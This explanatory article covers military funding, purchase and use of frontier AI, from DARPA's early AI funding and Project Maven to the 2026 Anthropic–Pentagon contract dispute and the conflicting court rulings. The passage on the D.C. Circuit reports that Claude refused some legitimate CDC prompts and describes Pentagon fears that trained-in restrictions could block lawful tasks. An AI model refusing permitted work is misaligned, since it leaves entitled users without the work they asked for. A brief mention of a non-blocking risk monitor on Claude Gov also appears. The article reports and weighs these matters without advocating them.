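# Military involvement in advanced AI development and whether to make it conditional on safety commitments

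## Forms of military involvement and kinds of safety condition

Armed forces fund research in artificial intelligence, buy AI systems and use them. Some of their suppliers say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A defence ministry might offer to fund such a company's research, or to use its current model for intelligence reports, logistics or the choice of targets. The company must decide whether to accept, and on what terms. It could ask for a promise that the model will never control a weapon without human supervision, for the right to test the model before soldiers rely on it, or only for payment. The ministry will have its own terms, and it may be able to find another supplier.

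Several American companies have faced this choice since 2017, and some have reversed their decision within a few years. The customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025.

Some writers use "general AI" more loosely. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) applies the term AGI to any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and notes that such a system need not be very sophisticated. The Pentagon buys access to these companies' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's developer is the company or body that trains it. A frontier model need not be general AI, but developers who aim at general AI expect to reach it through a succession of frontier models. A military that contracts for a current model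 therefore also starts a relationship with a developer that may later build general AI.

### Four forms of involvement

The oldest form is funding. A military research agency pays a university or a company to work on a problem, sometimes with no weapon or product in mind. The money speeds up the development of a capability or steers researchers toward problems that interest the funder.

When a military buys a finished model, the developer has already built the capability, often for civilian customers, and the sale changes who uses it and for what. The Pentagon now favours this route, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI (CDAO, 2025).

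In a state-led project, a government runs or directly controls the development of general AI. People who propose one often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Publicly known examples have been far more modest. Fitzgerald and colleagues list DSO-CA, a project at Singapore's main national defence research agency. The project had apparently become inactive by 2020, after its leader left.

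The remaining form is compulsion, where a government makes an unwilling company supply it. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make firms accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. A government can also penalise a company for refusing, without ordering it to supply anything. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused the Pentagon's contract terms in early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). This label means the government has found that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from covered contracts.

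A single contract can combine these forms. An army that pays a developer to adapt its model to military tasks is both buying a product and funding development. The distinctions still matter because people argue about "military AI" as though it were one thing, and an argument against one form may not apply to another.

The fear that military sponsorship will speed up a race between states applies most to funding and state-led projects, since both add directly to what AI can do. A purchase adds less, although the revenue helps pay for the next model and a rival state may react to the sale. Doubts about accuracy apply more to use than to funding. If present models make too many mistakes to help choose targets, that is a reason not to use them for targeting, but not a reason to turn down a grant for making models more accurate.

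Arguments from conscience also depend on the form of involvement. A researcher with a military grant can plausibly argue that the work is basic science and that its uses are for others to decide, although a critic may answer that the phrase "basic research" mainly obscures the eventual use. A company whose engineers install a model in a targeting system cannot make that argument.

The claim that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights is an argument against letting a seller restrict its customer. It does not show that the government may force a company to build something, and it gives little support to a secret state-led project about which the elected legislature knows almost nothing. Bargaining power also differs between forms of involvement. A seller can attach conditions if the buyer badly wants its model, a grant recipient mostly accepts the funder's conditions,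 and a company under compulsion may have no recourse except the courts.

### What a condition can require, and who sets it

"Safety conditions" covers at least five different demands.

| Condition | What it requires | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | The customer keeps the model out of named uses | Binding wording, and some way to notice a breach |
| Safety disclosure | One party gives another, or the public, information about the model's risks, tests and failures | A recipient with the access and skill to judge it |
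| Testing before use | The model passes trials before anyone relies on it | Trials that resemble the real task, and someone with authority to say no |
| Technical safeguards kept by the developer | The model or its filters block certain requests | Continued control over the version that the customer runs |
| Right to withdraw | The developer may stop supplying the model | A model that stops working when the developer leaves, or a contract that ends soon |

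The disputed use restrictions mostly concern autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

A developer can impose conditions on a military through a contract or through the usage policy that all its customers accept. A military can also impose conditions on a developer. The most important is the "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. A military may also hold itself to a standard. In November 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that most AI systems on offer were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's own ethical principles (The Intercept, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024).

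Legislatures can restrict both developers and militaries, by statute or by attaching conditions to funding. For example, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the terms of EU funding limited the Human Brain Project, a large research consortium based in Lausanne, to civil purposes. States can also bind one another by agreement, and a company cannot waive those limits in a contract.

Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows that the five kinds of condition do not always go together. The agreement covers the use of Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, on classified networks, which are government computer systems for secret information that outsiders, often including the developer, cannot access. According to Nolan, it names mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision, as purposes the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be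 used for". Experts told Nolan that this apparent use restriction puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, wrote that the company "affirms it can't veto usage". OpenAI's contract seemed to Bullock to hold a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text, and unpublished clauses may weaken the guarantee.

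### Military money and early AI research

A private funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that set out AI as a research programme, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Around the same time, the US Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA and now DARPA, opened an office for computing research. DARPA supplied most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s.

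For the first ten to fifteen years the agency asked for little in return. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems, but the leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. One large computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. Later the agency moved toward applied work tied to military needs. The Stanford Research Institute's programme around the robot Shakey made real advances in planning and machine vision, but critics attacked it because the agency's expectations had changed. In this period the military set the conditions for researchers, and those conditions concerned the usefulness of the work.

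DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" at a cost of about $600 million over five years. It named three first applications: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage the battles of an aircraft-carrier group. DARPA meant these to "pull" the underlying research by requiring abilities, such as vision, speech or planning, that did not yet exist. For example, according to the Good Science Project's history of the programme, planners considered the needs of the three applications when they set targets for speech recognition of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words amid noise.

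The plan's summary lists eight factors for choosing applications, including a major gain in defence capability, a realistic test of the technology and easy transfer to the armed services. None of the eight limits what the services might later do with the results. The plan does, however, acknowledge commanders' worries about how autonomous systems would behave during the shift from peace to war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. It also predicts that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automation.

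DARPA remained interested in general intelligence after the programme ended in 1993. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) trace the agency's long support for combining separate AI abilities in one system, which they regard as the key to general intelligence. This work included a project that produced Apple's assistant Siri and the contests that led to the first self-driving cars.

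### Project Maven

By the late 2010s the most advanced AI work had moved into large technology companies, and the Pentagon approached them as a customer. Its first major effort of this kind was Project Maven, which began in 2017. The military's 1,100 drones collected more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted machine learning to help analysts interpret it, which would improve the targeting of strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract in September 2017 and, The Intercept (2018) reported, tried to keep its role quiet by working through another contractor. Executives played the work down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

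News of the contract came out in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). The letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war". On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Work continued until the 18-month term ended in March 2019. In her announcement, Greene did not promise to refuse other military contracts.

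*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) placed Google employees' protest over Maven within the wider debate over autonomous weapons. Maven's software interpreted images for human analysts, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The employees objected to an earlier step in the chain that leads to a strike, and they demanded that Google refuse the work rather than seek better terms.

The protest was against all war work, but it ended in a narrower use restriction that Google placed on itself and could lift by itself. In the AI principles it adopted that month, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The same document said that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment,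 veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

### What the surveys of AGI projects counted

Two surveys from these years cover military links across the field. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. Few had military connections, and most of those were American academic groups with military funding, according to a summary from Baum's institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The 2020 survey searched more widely, found 72 active projects, and raised the 2017 count to 70.

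Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as having a military connection if it was part of a military organisation, received military money or worked with a military in any other way, even if the money paid for basic research or work unrelated to AGI. In 2020, 9 of the 72 projects had a connection, compared with 10 of 70 in 2017. The Human Brain Project and AERA, an Icelandic project that openly rejects military ties, had none. The researchers could not tell whether the other 61 projects in the 2020 count had a connection, but thought that many probably did not.

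Most of the nine were research programmes with grants from DARPA or the US Office of Naval Research. Two Chinese projects had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Only Cyc and Soar stood out for applied work. Cyc had helped US defence agencies with tasks such as terrorism analysis, and Soar's affiliated company advertised military products. The paper concluded that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, and that governments might matter mainly as regulators. It did not cover secret programmes.

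The low count is uncertain even as a historical record. The survey for 2017 did not list DeepMind among the projects with military connections, although its parent company had signed the Maven contract that September. The surveys also left out most work in deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless a project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They covered many small groups, and the few that would matter most to the Pentagon were among the 61 whose military connections were unknown.

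### From bans to contracts

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm. The new version still barred using the service to develop or use weapons but dropped the reference to the military. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted clearer rules and room for some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, saw the change as a move away from safety and toward requiring only that uses be legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected that a weapon cannot be separated from the command systems around it, so a company could support warfare while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

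Google followed on February 4, 2025, when it removed its promises about weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI* post replaced the list of forbidden uses with a case-by-case judgement of whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" and a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law. It gave global competition as a reason, which the 2018 principles had not done, and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post also described AGI as "coming into sharper focus".

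On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though it may spend less than that. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task with several steps instead of answering one question. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would serve, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection as areas of interest.

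OpenAI and Google DeepMind would now both count as connected to the military under the surveys' rule. Military connections have also changed from grants for university research to the supply of working frontier models. Nolan reported that by May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted "any lawful use" or similar terms for classified systems, and that only Anthropic had refused.

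Google's staff protested again that spring. About a thousand people signed the new letter, and the company kept the contract. One of its researchers told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. The researcher worried instead that the terms companies accept for today's models will be hard to tighten once the models are far more capable.

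## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied the US military for more than a year before their dispute over terms began. The dispute is the most direct test so far of what happens when a developer insists on conditions and a military refuses them. Two federal courts ruled on the Pentagon's response within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

Much of the public record comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, granted when neither side can show a real dispute over the important facts. Lin took many of her facts from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives. Those facts count as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them, and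 no witness was cross-examined at a trial. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, issued the opposing decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25.

### Claude's military use before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor, according to an earlier order by Lin (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers and delivered through partner companies.

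Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its civilian one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would choose and strike targets on its own.

Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce the policy. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

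While those terms applied, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified government work, and in July Anthropic received the contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's records from before March 2, 2026 contain no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic.

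### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

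Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI. The Pentagon held that the law, not a vendor, should limit military operations. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The two sides later gave different accounts of one exchange. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon could ask for an exception to one of the limits, but would have to call the company in real time to get it. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in the chain of operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and treated the remark as an offer to be flexible. Both descriptions are partly right, because allowing exceptions loosens the ban but requires someone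 at the company to grant them, perhaps during an operation.

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the Pentagon's bargaining position a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order appeared in a memorandum on AI strategy, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, any deal that preserved Anthropic's two limits would have required an exception to Hegseth's policy.

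The argument also became public that month. Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Newspapers cited unnamed sources in reports on the negotiations, and quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

A military operation added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".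 Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic took no known step to stop Claude's use in the operation, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

### The two threats of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the following account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. At the end he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m.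 on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on compulsory defence orders, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

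The two threats rest on contradictory claims about Anthropic. Designating the company implies that it is too dangerous to keep using, while compelling it implies that the Pentagon cannot do without it. As bargaining tools, however, both threats served to make refusal more damaging. A seller that rejects a buyer's terms normally loses only the sale, but either threat, if carried out, would have harmed Anthropic far more than losing the contract.

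Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon was asking for. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

### The orders of February 27 and March 3

On February 27, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. But agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His post also forbade any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military to do any business with the company. Taken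 literally, this would have forced an aircraft maker that used Claude for payroll to give up either Claude or its Pentagon contracts.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it was ending all use of it. In the following days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took similar steps.

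Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum he finished on March 2. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an approval role. In his account, the risk rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and when its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

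Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the determination itself until March 19. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

Negotiations continued briefly even after the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

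### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and much of the courts' disagreement comes from the differences between them. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. Congress passed it out of concern that global supply chains exposed military networks to malicious or counterfeit components. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act), lets agencies in general exclude information technology that poses a national security risk. Hegseth used the Act's power in 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

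| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
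| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the decision, or soon afterwards if national security is urgent |
| Court | Ordinary federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

An early analysis in Lawfare found no case law on either statute and no American company known to have been designated under them. The judges therefore had no precedent for applying these laws to a domestic supplier that openly disagrees with its customer.

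Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk, and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". In practice, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but defence contractors could not use it on Pentagon contracts.

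### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin's final order in August held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under section 3252. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still defeat that claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

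Judge Lin relied largely on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the president had called it "RADICAL LEFT". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal, although the same restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms throughout the relationship without troubling the Pentagon.

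The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the clause. It argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment. This argument about timing is reasonable, since the refusal and the publicity came together. Lin rejected it partly because the Pentagon had said in another filing in the case that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, regardless of the contract's terms. Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the clause.

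Lin held that due process required the government to hear Anthropic before labelling the company a security risk and barring it from federal work, unless there was a real emergency. She thought a hearing would have mattered because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic's executives swore that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and argued instead that a future version might contain flaws that are hard to detect. Lin answered that this concern was not urgent because the Pentagon decides when to install a future version.

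She based her reading of section 3252 on the word "adversary" and the covert acts listed after it. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to show that he considered milder measures, and his notices to Congress omitted the legally required discussion of them. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

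The government's conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate as an essential supplier a few days before he designated it a threat, and a day after the designation Michael said that a deal was close. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports in the record said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

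The ruling gives a developer no right to a military contract on its own terms. Lin repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose any vendor, and her injunction had never required it to use Claude. She objected to the measures that went beyond ending the relationship with Anthropic.

Critics thought she had underestimated the Pentagon's difficulty. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's supporters there included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

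### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their questions at the May 19 hearing had suggested the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The majority began from the broader wording of the 2018 Act, which defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition requires no bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny.

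According to the majority, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. The company admits that it does this to stop the model from performing tasks the company wants to prevent. The D.C. Circuit found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

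Lin had examined one case of refused requests and given it little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude declined some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. That weakens the case as evidence about Claude Gov. But the case does show that safety training can unintentionally block legitimate government work, and under the majority's definition the lack of intent does not help the supplier.

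Anthropic pointed out that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", but the majority's decision did not depend on one. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour anew with each version it trains, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". To keep up with the technology, a military has to install new versions, so it depends on the developer's choices each time. Lin had considered the same dependence and drawn the opposite conclusion, because the Pentagon can test each new version and decline it.

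The 2018 Act also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted his preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. It also rejected the complaint about notice, reasoning that any error in skipping advance notice had done no harm. The Pentagon had since sent Anthropic its supporting materials, the company had responded, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on June 3. On due process, the majority thought the need for speed justified holding a hearing after the exclusion rather than before it.

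The judges agreed that the Constitution's free speech protections cover Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety. But they found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. In the 2018 Act, the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often interpret a general word by the specific ones around it. Henderson therefore concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She found that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

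In the passages quoted by Bot Mutiny, Henderson also worried that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he asked for or face the same label. Clearinghouse's summary of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk. That appears to be a mistake, since she argued the reverse in her own words.

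The statutory text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 Act where section 3252 has "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", which suggests that it wanted a broader law. Yet most of the acts listed are still those of spies and saboteurs. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind support a different reading.

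### Where the two courts conflict

The rulings are formally compatible. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because its definition is narrower than the 2018 Act's. The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both full of insults, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act.

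The courts' conflict over speech and due process is harder to explain away, because the government relied on Michael's memorandum in both. The judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. If it acted because Anthropic refused the clause, as the D.C. Circuit held, accepting the clause should have removed the risk. But the Pentagon had said in Lin's court that the risk existed whatever the contract's terms. If the risk instead comes from a developer's power to shape a model through training, OpenAI and Google pose it too. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

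The Pentagon's best answer is probably that every developer can train a model to refuse lawful military tasks, but Anthropic had also announced that there were lawful tasks it did not want its model to perform. A buyer may reasonably see more risk in a supplier that has both the ability to interfere and a stated reason to do so.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company planning to sabotage its customer would be unlikely to publish its objections first. Anthropic had put its limits in a contract, where the Pentagon could read them, plan around them or choose another product. On this view, the open refusal is evidence of honesty. It may still not reassure a commander, who wants to know whether the next version will work and may not care why it fails.

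### The rehearing petition, the phase-out and the replacements

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the petition, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

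The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed earlier rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing. Meanwhile the exclusion remains in force. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

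The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude in March, according to Clearinghouse. The 180 days it had allowed for removal ended at the start of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was lawful. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, neither lawsuit can force the Pentagon to buy Claude again, so the company will have to persuade it to.

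By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for AI on its classified networks. The agreements confirmed Hegseth's remark in February that other vendors were available, and Anthropic lost most of its bargaining power as a result. A developer's refusal limits what a military can do only if the developer's model is much better than its competitors' models or if those competitors also refuse.

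### The cost of refusal and the open legal questions

Neither court suggested that Anthropic broke the law by refusing the clause. A developer may set conditions on military use, and a military may respond by buying elsewhere. The courts disagree about how much further the government can go. Lin's ruling forbids a government-wide ban and a boycott by all military contractors. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still allows the Pentagon to remove Anthropic from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

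Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made this forecast as a litigant, and it assumes restrictions that Lin has since struck down. The losses in the record are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about the relationship. The government pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

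Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment to Anthropic's. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company deciding whether to ask the Pentagon for a use restriction now has to consider that it could be excluded as well as lose the sale.

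The majority's reasoning may matter even more for technical safeguards than for contract terms. Unlike a contract clause, training changes how a model behaves, and the majority treated training a model to decline tasks as a form of manipulation. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests. The ruling does not make such training unlawful, and the Pentagon would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. But if the full court leaves the definition unchanged, an agency could cite a developer's ordinary safety work as part of the case for excluding that developer.

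No court has ruled on Hegseth's other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. Because the Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic instead, neither court had to decide whether the government can use the Act to force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions, or to train a new version that performs tasks the existing one refuses. Ordering a new version would demand more of a company than requiring it to give a military customer priority for an existing product, because its engineers would have to make something new.

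## The case for keeping militaries out of advanced AI development

Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude and accepted nearly everything else the Pentagon wanted. Other people think developers and researchers should stay out of military work altogether. They draw the line in different places. Some turn down every military grant, some boycott a single programme, and some refuse only weapons work. Their reasons also differ, so a good answer to one may not address the others.

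### Conscience and complicity

Benjamin Kuipers, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Michigan, has worked on AI for more than fifty years. During the Vietnam War he decided to apply for conscientious objector status. He then realised, he told Swarthmore College's magazine, that he had not settled what he would do if he were refused. He faced a similar choice after his doctorate, when he was offered research funding connected with cruise missiles. He declined it and has kept to that policy since.

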